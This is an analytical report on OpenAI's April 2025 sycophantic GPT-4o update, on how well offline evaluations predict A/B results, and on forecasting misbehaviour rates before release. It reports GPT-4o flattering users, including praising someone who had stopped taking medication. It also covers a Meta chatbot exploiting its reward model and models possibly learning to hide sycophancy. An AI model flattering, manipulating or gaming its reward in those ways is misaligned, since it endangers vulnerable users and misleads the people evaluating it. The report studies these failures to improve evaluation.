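The A/B test was also partly circular because OpenAI had trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. InstructGPT's evaluation was similarly circular, since it used raters whose judgments had helped train the model.

A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch either. OpenAI was already developing tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases. Its research on emotional reliance on chatbots was not yet part of the release process.

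OpenAI says it had to choose whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April mention better memory and problem-solving, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users soon posted examples of obvious changes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

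By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which it says took about 24 hours. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying subscribers were still waiting.

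In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. It disclosed those doubts in its second account, on 2 May.

### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025, The New York Times published a longer history, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four unnamed employees said that users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. An unnamed member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH had felt off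 to the team.

OpenAI's own account broadly supports both points, but another detail in the article fits that account less well. Three unnamed employees said that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article gives no date for the channel, but its order implies that the team created it before the launch. If so, the team's concern was more specific than a feeling that something was off. OpenAI says that some testers were more worried about tone and style, and also that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Perhaps some people had identified the problem as sycophancy while others still described it as a problem of tone.

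The rollback restored a version from late March, called GG, which was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The A/B test therefore probably compared HH, a very sycophantic model, with GG, a less sycophantic one. It is unclear whether the expert testers had objected to GG, but if they hadn't, they had missed the same fault a month earlier.

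OpenAI also had some reason to doubt that more daily visits were a good sign. In March it had published research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more. The safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three unnamed employees, that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not adopt the suggestion until months later.

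### Whether the testers should have prevailed

Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers, and OpenAI itself calls the launch "the wrong call". Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as saying, "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos explains that the data are usually accurate but measure the wrong thing.

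That explanation fits this case well. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, while the testers judged whether it behaved as OpenAI intended. Since people often like flattery, their approval was no evidence against the testers' concern. The argument for delaying the launch is therefore that nobody had checked whether the testers were right, and it holds even if expert testers aren't right most of the time.

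The A/B test may have measured users' preferences accurately despite the public outcry. The people who complained loudest were not a random sample, and most users may have still liked the model. Lambert asks whether it was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate.

Lambert also explains why release teams distrust testers' gut feelings. Models often feel odd, and even experienced testers can struggle to say what is wrong or whether they are imagining it, while the team may have hundreds of measurements that look good. On this view, the remedy is a test for the specific problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI drew much the same lesson and decided to speed up its existing work on sycophancy tests. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

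With a specific test, a team can compare versions and set a limit before it sees the results, but someone has to identify a fault before the team can test for it. Hands-on testing is most useful for faults that nobody has identified yet, so if the company replaced it with a sycophancy test, it could miss the next unexpected fault.

A team can instead use testers' unease to design a test. The testers mark the replies that bother them and try to say what those replies have in common, and colleagues write prompts likely to bring out the same behaviour. If the old model flatters people in 10% of its replies to these prompts and the new one in 20%, about 200 replies from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team could probably do this in a few days. If it finds no difference, it has a much better reason to overrule the testers than a good A/B result would provide.

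Others blame the reward signal. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit. He quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, a user who dreams of opening a café wants to hear that it will succeed, but a hired rater judging the same answer has no stake in the café.

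Fixing the reward is attractive because it prevents the fault instead of relying on someone to catch it. But the new thumbs signal probably wasn't the whole cause. OpenAI says the April update introduced that signal, and GG was already sycophantic in March. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who blamed unintended effects of the system message that HH launched with. Training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the results would provide the clearest evidence, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison.

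A better reward would not have stopped the A/B test itself from favouring versions that keep users coming back. Lambert says that people who train model behaviour at leading companies aren't thinking about keeping users coming back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate of return had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Both can be true, because choosing among versions by return rate favours whatever brings people back, even if nobody trained for it. Choosing among Arena variants by votes similarly favours whatever wins votes.

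### How often testers raise false alarms

In April 2025 testers had doubts about the model, the company launched it anyway, and it turned out badly. We can't infer from this one case how often testers have doubts about models that turn out well. A company has little reason to publish a post-mortem when a launch succeeds despite testers' doubts, and if doubts stop a launch, nobody finds out whether they were justified.

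Suppose a developer reviews 100 updates, five of which have a serious behavioural fault, and its testers object to four of those five. How much weight an objection deserves then depends on how often the testers object to the other 95.

| Share of good updates they object to | Objections to good updates | Objections to bad updates | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 4 | 67% |
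| 20% | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| 60% | 57 | 4 | 7% |

The events of April 2025 are compatible with every row. In the first row, blocking every update that testers object to is worthwhile if a bad launch does at least half as much damage as a needless block. In the last row, it is worthwhile only if a bad launch does at least about 14 times as much damage.

The balance also depends on whether an objection delays an update or cancels it. Cancelling a good update deprives users of improvements, but delaying it for a few days does little harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short-lived bad release could reach many people. A brief delay for further testing is therefore easy to justify even if most objections are false alarms, while cancelling an update requires better evidence that the testers are usually right.

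Developers could collect that evidence by having testers record their objections and the problems they expect before seeing the A/B results, then checking these predictions after launch. A track record would take a long time to build, because OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year. In the meantime, a developer could give testers a version deliberately trained to flatter, along with the current model under a new name. Objections to the flattering version would show what testers can catch, and objections to the renamed model would roughly indicate their false alarm rate.

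### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised changes in both of its accounts, and some of these changes later appeared in its safety reports, called system cards. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out in August 2025, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that November, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for new default models in ChatGPT, in August 2026. The table compares the promises with these cards and with OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026.

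| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Scores in the GPT-5 card, but none in the GPT-5.1 addendum and no section on it in the GPT-5.6 card |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even on qualitative signals | No blocked launch in the three cards or the release notes |
| Improve offline evaluations | Tests of mental health and emotional reliance by November 2025, with simulated long conversations by August 2026 |
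| Improve A/B tests | Measurement of sycophancy for GPT-5 and of undesired responses in sensitive situations for GPT-5.1 |
| Sometimes let interested users try a model first, in an "alpha" phase | No mention in the release notes |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Regular announcements, but limitations only for some |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Hard to judge from outside |
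| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | No measure of it in the release notes |
| Let users choose among personalities | Available by November 2025 |

The change to A/B tests is the clearest improvement. In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy was lower with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. The GPT-5 system card gives no absolute prevalence for real traffic, so we can't tell how much sycophancy remained there.

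OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so a lower score on a similar test was to be expected. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the drop in blatant sycophancy but warns that training against a specific fault may teach models to hide it better.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to block launches, because the addendum doesn't say how large a decline would stop one. On deliberately difficult conversations, GPT-5.1 Instant avoided encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance 94.5% of the time. That was much better than the August version's 68.8% but worse than the October version's 98.6%, and the failure rate had almost quadrupled since October. Early A/B measurements also pointed to a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model anyway and said it was investigating.

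The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four unnamed employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and described its Instant version as more conversational. The timing alone doesn't prove that the goal influenced the launch.

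In August 2026 OpenAI's offline and online tests disagreed again. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model, a statistically significant decline. Online experiments found no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI launched the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This decision was better informed than the one in April 2025 because the online experiments measured the same harm as the offline test. But when responses are this rare, a small A/B test is only weak evidence that they haven't increased.

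In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more responses with content flags. The release notes from that month also list known limitations of a new voice mode, such as occasional drops in audio quality, but OpenAI listed no limitations for five updates to tone and style between January and May 2026. One of these updates reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which seem designed to keep people talking and had evidently reached users.

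In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes. It also asked who had approved the April update and what scores the company had required for release. Investigators may be able to answer those questions. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention.

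## How well tests before release predict A/B results

OpenAI's launches show that tests before release can disagree with A/B tests, but there are too few launches to estimate how often. Estimating that requires a record of many updates, each with a score from before release (an offline score) and a result from live users. Microsoft and Meta published such records in the second half of 2026. Most of their offline scores came from software, so the records are better evidence about automated graders than about hired raters.

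### Counting correct, missed and wrong-direction calls

To test how well an offline score predicts A/B results, a developer first fixes the prompts, the graders and the rule that turns a score into a prediction, because anyone who can adjust the score after seeing the results can make it fit them. The developer then scores each new update and records a prediction before running the A/B test. Meta tried 32 formulas on past experiments before choosing one. The best of the 32 will fit those experiments partly by luck, and measuring how much requires new experiments.

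Each prediction is either a call, meaning that the update will do better or worse than the current model, or no call, because the difference in scores is too small. Suppose a developer does this for 20 updates:

| | A/B test: better | A/B test: worse | A/B test: no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted better | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted worse | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No call | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The developer made 14 calls, of which eight were correct and one was in the wrong direction. In the other five cases the A/B test found no clear difference, although some of those calls may have been right, since a small A/B test can miss a real effect. The developer also missed two clear differences by making no call. Precision is the share of calls that were correct (8 of 14, or 57%), and recall is the share of clear A/B differences that the developer called correctly (8 of 11, or 73%). F1 combines the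 two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct calls}}{\text{calls} + \text{clear A/B differences}} = \frac{16}{14 + 11} = 64\%$$

F1 gives little weight to the most harmful mistake, which is predicting the wrong direction. If the developer had made no call on the update it got backwards, F1 would rise only to 67%, but acting on that call would have meant releasing a worse model. Wrong-direction calls therefore need to be counted separately.

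For comparison with the 64%, predicting "better" for all 20 updates would give an F1 of 45%, with four wrong-direction calls. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes how the lack of such a baseline misleads buyers of tools that predict which of two web page designs will win an A/B test. Published collections consist mostly of tests that the new design won, so a tool that always picks the new design is right about 75% to 85% of the time but doesn't help anyone decide.

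### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a release team needs to know whether changes in an automated grader's score go with changes in the A/B outcome across many updates, and that checking the grader against human labels doesn't show this. Medical researchers had the same problem with blood tests and other markers. A marker can be associated with survival among patients, but a drug that improves it may not help anyone live longer. Similarly, users may like clear answers, but an update that makes answers clearer by tripling their length could drive users away. The argument applies equally to scores from hired raters.

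Noise makes this relationship harder to test because it makes a good score look less predictive than it is. In Schultzberg's running example, true changes in the offline score explain 60% of the variation in true A/B effects. But offline tests and A/B tests both have limited samples, so only 80% of the variation in measured score changes and 50% of the variation in measured A/B effects is real. The score then appears to explain only 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%, of the variation in measured A/B effects.

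Developers mostly run A/B tests on updates that have already done well offline, and this narrower range of scores also weakens the correlation between offline scores and A/B effects. If scores and effects follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6 across all updates, the correlation falls to about 0.41 among the half with the highest offline scores and 0.29 among the top tenth.

A grader's error rates can also differ between the two models. Suppose the old model answers 63% of prompts well and the new one 65%. The grader passes 90% of the old model's good answers but only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, and it wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either. Overall, it passes 58.55% of the old model's answers and 58.3% of the new one's, so a real improvement looks like a slight loss. If raters instead miss more of the new model's errors than of the old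 one's, the new model looks better than it is.

Even a precise score may measure the wrong thing. Schultzberg analysed 183 experiments in which the media site Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings and click counts both had little noise, but even after correction for that noise, differences in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. This isn't very surprising, since a vague headline can make people curious. Rating how curious each headline would make readers might have predicted clicks better.

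### Twenty experiments on GitHub Copilot

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares five offline benchmarks with 20 completed A/B tests. One benchmark, Simulation Tests, replays recorded editing sessions and compares the model's suggestion with edits that people have labelled bad (0 points), acceptable (0.1) or good (1). If the suggestion matches none of them, a language model scores it, using the labelled edits as examples. Of the other four benchmarks, one runs completed code against software tests, one counts the kinds of suggestion a model makes, one uses a language model to judge edits in situations where programmers had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion, and one checks 19 cases based on known failures.

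The researchers analysed two phases of development separately and based most of the correlations on eight to ten experiments. None of the associations they show was statistically significant after correction for the number of pairs tested. The table shows the rank correlations between the total Simulation Tests score and what happened to suggestions in the A/B tests.

| Number of suggestions per user | First phase | Second phase |
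|---|---|---|
| Shown | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The 0.84 correlation could be due to chance, since some strong correlations will turn up among so many pairs. If the pattern is real, models with higher scores showed users more suggestions, and users mostly dismissed or ignored the extra ones. The benchmark's scoring could explain this. The total covers only cases in which a suggestion is wanted, so a model loses no points by suggesting too often. A separate measure covers cases in which the model should avoid a bad suggestion.

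The benchmark based on programmers' past reactions looked more promising. Models that scored higher on it tended to get fewer dismissals, with correlations of −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second, though the second could plausibly be anywhere from −0.92 to +0.34.

The benchmarks may still be useful despite these results. With ten experiments, a true correlation of 0.5 has only about a 30% chance of reaching significance, even before correction for multiple tests. Microsoft had also already filtered the models heavily, choosing 24 candidates for A/B tests from 223 training runs based on the benchmarks, its staff's experience and human evaluation studies. It stopped four of the A/B tests early, mostly because of clear regressions, and left them out of the analysis. The benchmarks may have been good at screening out bad models but poor at ranking the rest.

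A correlation may also be weak because the A/B measures are incomplete. Most of the first-phase candidates that Microsoft rejected had faults that people noticed while using them, such as duplicated code, malformed edits or insertions in the wrong place. Because A/B measures can miss such faults, as they did with the misplaced insertions, the team created the set of 19 cases. In the second phase, scores on this set had almost no relation to how much suggested code users kept (correlations of 0.13 and 0.06). These results suggest that the set is a poor predictor of A/B results, but it is still a reasonable way to check that old faults haven't returned.

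The software around the model also made prediction harder. When Microsoft tested its final model without changing the editor, dismissals rose by 12.2%. In a separate experiment, it combined the same model with four changes to how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, and dismissals fell by 10.1%. Neither result would remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but if the difference is real, no score for the model alone could have predicted both results, because both experiments used the same model.

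### Meta's forecasts of engagement

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried to predict how changes to a Meta assistant would affect users' engagement over seven days. Each model responded to the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations. A classifier trained on earlier conversations then estimated the probability that a user would return within six hours of each response. The raw score is the difference between the new model's average estimated probability and the old model's. The calibrated score adds three features that Meta knew before the A/B test, including whether the new model belonged to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

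The study covers 489 comparisons between a new version and an old one, from 27 experiments. Meta had used some of the first 286 to develop the score. It then froze the score and applied it to 90 new comparisons from five experiments, which exposed a serious fault in the raw score. Finally, it applied the score to 113 more comparisons from eight experiments, and this last group is the fairest test.

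| 113 comparisons | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear A/B difference | 17 | 17 |
| Clear A/B differences with no call | 13 | 10 |
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from 35 comparisons between models in different tiers. The raw score gave predictions for 32 of these, and 31 were in the wrong direction. The calibrated score got 33 of the 35 right. In the earlier data, 57 of the raw score's 64 predictions for different-tier comparisons were correct, so the relationship had reversed in the newer experiments. A developer who validated the raw score once, on the earlier data, and kept relying on it would have got almost all of the newer different-tier predictions wrong.

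The tier label corrected the reversal. In the group of 90, the label alone would have correctly predicted the direction of all 22 comparisons between tiers. Using it is legitimate because Meta knew it beforehand, but it describes which models were being compared and doesn't measure the quality of their answers.

Within a tier, the calibrated score's advantage almost disappeared. On the 78 same-tier comparisons in the last group, its F1 was 66.7%, compared with 63.0% for the raw score, and the improvement could plausibly be zero. It did worse in the group of 90, where none of its 12 same-tier calls matched a clear A/B difference and it missed the only clear same-tier difference. Across both groups, 25 of its 54 same-tier calls were correct, though none was in the wrong direction.

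The same-tier result matters more in practice. Meta uses the score to decide which training checkpoints to A/B test and which system prompts to promote, and these choices are mostly between models in the same tier. The overall F1 of 81.1% combines these comparisons with easier ones. Schultzberg shows how misleading such a combination can be by constructing an example with two kinds of update. Within each kind, offline scores don't predict A/B effects, but when he pools the two, the score appears to explain 81% of the variation in those effects.

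### Other automated graders

Li and colleagues also compared their score with five other evaluators used at Meta, some of them language models acting as judges and others rule-based checks. On 157 comparisons from seven experiments, the calibrated score had an F1 of 72.4% and the raw score 55.0%. The other evaluators scored 46.7%, 45.8%, 43.9%, 16.7% and 0%. The 46.7% and 45.8% are approximate because the researchers had to read those evaluators' win rates from screenshots. As a rough baseline, guessing directions at random scored 41.0% on the earlier set of 286 comparisons.

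A low score here means an evaluator is a poor guide to engagement, but not that it is bad at checking accuracy or style, if that was its purpose. Language models may also associate engagement with the wrong qualities in a text. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and asked language models to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. When asked for higher engagement, the models added more evidence and step-by-step reasoning, while the answers that people voted for stood out more for emotion and style. This is only a possible explanation, because votes depend on more than the text and writing an answer isn't the same as grading one.

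Another automated grader did better in *A/B Agent* (2026), where a language model scored proposed product strategies for correctness, feasibility and other qualities. Its overall scores correlated at 0.67 with A/B results, and its correctness scores at 0.74. Judging product strategies differs from judging a chatbot's replies, but the result is a reason not to dismiss automated graders entirely.

Longer test conversations may help too. In one of Li and colleagues' analyses, 250 carefully chosen conversations, each continued for three turns with a simulated user, gave an F1 of 79.8%. Scoring single responses in all 5,000 conversations gave 77.6% and cost about five times as much. But the researchers used the same data to pick the best setting and to measure its F1, and on a broader set of comparisons the gain from continuing conversations was too uncertain to rely on.

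### What Meta's result leaves open

Meta made each prediction before the corresponding experiment, but the researchers chose how to analyse the predictions, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes. The 113 comparisons also aren't independent, because many share an experiment. In the largest experiment, with 36 comparisons, the calibrated score's F1 was only 51.6%. Averaging across the eight experiments instead of pooling their comparisons lowers the F1 from 81.1% to 63.0%, although three of the eight had only one comparison. The study covers only updates that reached an A/B test, so it can't show how many good ones a developer would discard by following the score.

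The larger problem is that offline scores are meant to predict engagement, which Li and colleagues state is not the same as user welfare. A score that predicted users' reactions perfectly would have favoured the GPT-4o update of April 2025. An offline score that predicts A/B results more accurately is a better substitute for the A/B test, but it also reproduces more of the test's errors.

### Hired raters compared with live users

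Neither study measures how well hired raters' judgements alone predict A/B results. People labelled the reference edits in Microsoft's Simulation Tests, but Microsoft's analysis doesn't compare its human evaluation studies with A/B results. Meta's comparison evaluators were all automated.

The closest published comparison, from Nie and colleagues, is very small. Before the public launch of Meta's character chatbots, annotators talked to each new version and the previous one side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. They preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Meta also ran small A/B tests of versions 2, 3 and 4, and engagement rose each time, though some margins of error included zero.

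Raters and users both favored the new version all three times, but three increases can't show that raters predict A/B results. Always predicting that the new version was better would also have been right all three times. The win rates were also so close to 50% that they are hard to distinguish from a tie. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 52.5% from 50% requires about 3,100 independent comparisons, and a true win rate of 50.2% requires about 490,000.

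For the period after the launch, Nie and colleagues report win rates from reward models they had trained on annotators' preferences. Successful versions typically won between 50% and 65% of these automated comparisons on prompts from users. Version 12 won 70.7%, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Its win rate on prompts from internal testers was only 43.7%, and the team concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. A formula that assumes higher scores always mean better results, as Schultzberg's simple model does, would have predicted a large gain for version 12.

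*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a process of checking how consistently people rate answers, tuning automated judges and then running A/B tests. Customer satisfaction rose for all five agents developed this way. This is good evidence for the process as a whole, but it doesn't show whether raters could have identified an agent that customers would dislike, because none of the five failed.

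The question of whether tests before release predict A/B results predates chatbots. Search companies have long paid people to grade how relevant a page is to a query, and have also tested ranking changes on live users. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2018 to 2024 on whether offline measures predict online results for recommendations and product search. Lessons from these systems may not apply to chatbots, because a relevance grade concerns one item and one query, while a chatbot's reply affects what the user says next.

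For chatbots, there is hardly any direct evidence on how well hired raters' preferences predict A/B results. A developer could produce some with little extra work by having the same kind of raters compare each candidate with the current model, recording the win rates before the A/B test, and also A/B testing a few safe candidates that it would normally have rejected. If the true correlation were 0.5, about 30 A/B tests would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Microsoft ran 24 for one product, so 30 is feasible for a large company.

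### When a score can replace the A/B test

An offline score can help a developer decide which updates to test first even if it isn't very accurate, but it must be much more accurate to justify releasing an update without an A/B test. In Schultzberg's example, where the score explains 60% of the variation in true effects, a developer who accepts at most a 10% risk of being wrong could use the score alone to release 14% of updates and drop another 6%, but would have to A/B test the remaining 80%. By the same calculation, an Upworthy headline would have needed an improvement of at least 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the test, so none could have skipped it.

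Few developers have enough past experiments to set these thresholds reliably. In Schultzberg's simulations, developers wanted at most 5% of the updates they released without a test to be ones that didn't help. Among developers with 100 past experiments, 20% ended up with a rule that exceeded this limit, compared with 6% of those with 400.

A developer that stops A/B testing its highest-scoring updates can no longer check whether high scores still predict good results. Version 12 of Meta's chatbot, which had an unusually high score but disappointing results, is the sort of update that would be released without a test. Schultzberg proposes running A/B tests on a random sample of the updates that would have been released on the basis of their scores anyway. Suppose a developer tests ten of these a year and expects one in ten to be harmful. It would find three or more harmful updates only about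 7% of the time if the rate were still 10%, but about 83% of the time if the rate had risen to 40%. Ten tests would therefore probably reveal a large drop in the score's predictive value, but not a modest one.

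## Estimating how often a model misbehaves in deployment

To know how often a model will encourage a delusion, or claim to have run a search that it never ran, a developer needs to estimate prevalence, the share of responses in production traffic that show the behaviour. An offline score that predicts users' reactions doesn't measure this. Most safety tests can't measure it either, because developers deliberately fill them with difficult prompts.

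### Why a failure rate on hard prompts is not a rate in use

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model on the same set of prompts, most of them from people in crisis:

| Kind of prompt | Share of test | Share of traffic | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in crisis | 70% | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |
| Health or relationship advice | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 10% | 89.9% | 0.01% | 0.15% |

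A model's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is. With the test's mix of prompts, the rate falls from 21.2% for the old model to 7.1% for the new one. With the mix in real traffic, the old model fails 30 + 100 + 9 = 139 times in 100,000 responses and the new one 10 + 50 + 135 = 195 times. The new model fails a third as often on the test but 40% more often in use because it has a small new fault in ordinary conversations, which the test barely covers.

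Reweighting corrects the mix of prompt types but not how hard the prompts of each type are. OpenAI builds its hard tests around cases that existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A 30% failure rate on crisis prompts chosen this way would overstate the rate in typical crisis conversations, and the developer can't know by how much without sampling typical ones.

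A model can fail hard test prompts far more often than it misbehaves in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports both rates for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The model failed 21.0% of hard prompts about harassment, but only about 63 of every 100,000 production responses contained disallowed harassment, a rate about 330 times lower. Failure rates on hard prompts also don't show which problems are most common in production. GPT-5.4 failed hard prompts about violence 2.5 times as often as those about sexual content, but in production it wrote disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violent content.

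Hard prompts are still the practical way to examine severe situations that a random sample would rarely include.

### Three results on sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the models' responses or giving advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports psychiatrists' and psychologists' reviews of more than 1,800 responses, automated scores for responses to difficult test prompts, and an estimate of how responses changed in production traffic.

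| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review: fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| Difficult test prompts: compliant responses, August GPT-5 and October GPT-5 | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Production traffic: estimated fall in non-compliant responses | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
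| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

Averaging the 39% and the 65% for psychosis and mania would be meaningless because the two figures measure different things. The clinicians judged whether responses to difficult conversations were desirable, and they compared the new model with GPT-4o. The automated graders checked responses against OpenAI's written guidelines and compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5. The production estimates also use the August version as their baseline, but they cover real conversations. For self-harm, they include the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced alongside the model.

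The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses. That much inconsistency can hide a large part of an improvement. Suppose the true rate of undesired responses fell from 40% to 16%, a relative drop of 60%. Clinicians who are each right 85% of the time would mark 43% of responses as undesired before the change and 26% after, a relative drop of only 39%.

The test-prompt results depend on which prompts OpenAI used. Failures fell from 23% to 9% in the table, but they fell less in two other self-harm categories that OpenAI's addendum reports for the same two versions of GPT-5 (from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%). Prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them also put the August version at a disadvantage, since another model may not share all of its weaknesses.

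Only the production estimate concerns real use, but it gives a 65% fall in non-compliant responses without the starting rate. OpenAI estimates that 10 in every 100,000 messages (0.01%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 20% of the responses to those messages had been non-compliant, the rate would have fallen from 2 to 0.7 per 100,000 messages. If 2% had been, it would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.07. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

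Rates per message also look smaller than rates per person. The 0.15% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent amount to roughly 1.2 million people a week. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) attributes this figure to OpenAI.

### Simulating a deployment before release

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating rates in use before a model's release, which it calls Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

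1. Developers sample users' messages at random from the current model's recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Developers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind, and count how often each occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
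5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would produce hateful content by having it reply to conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. Graders found hateful content in 25.1 of every 100,000 replies, compared with GPT-5.2's production rate of 17.9. After release the rate was 39.0, so the forecast was right about the increase but too low.

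Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, with 20 kinds of misbehaviour ranging from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release and revised them afterwards with an improved simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the production results when they made the revisions.

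### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard-prompt tests on nine kinds of disallowed content over three launches. In 13 cases the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

The whole difference between the simulation and the hard prompts comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. Every model had passed all the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. This is a fair criticism of the hard prompts, because a test that every model passes is useless for forecasting. But on the ten cases that don't concern extremism, the simulation was right only slightly more often, with nine correct predictions to the hard prompts' seven.

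A naive forecast that every rate would stay the same was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the main hypothesis that it would do better (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on large changes, and nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

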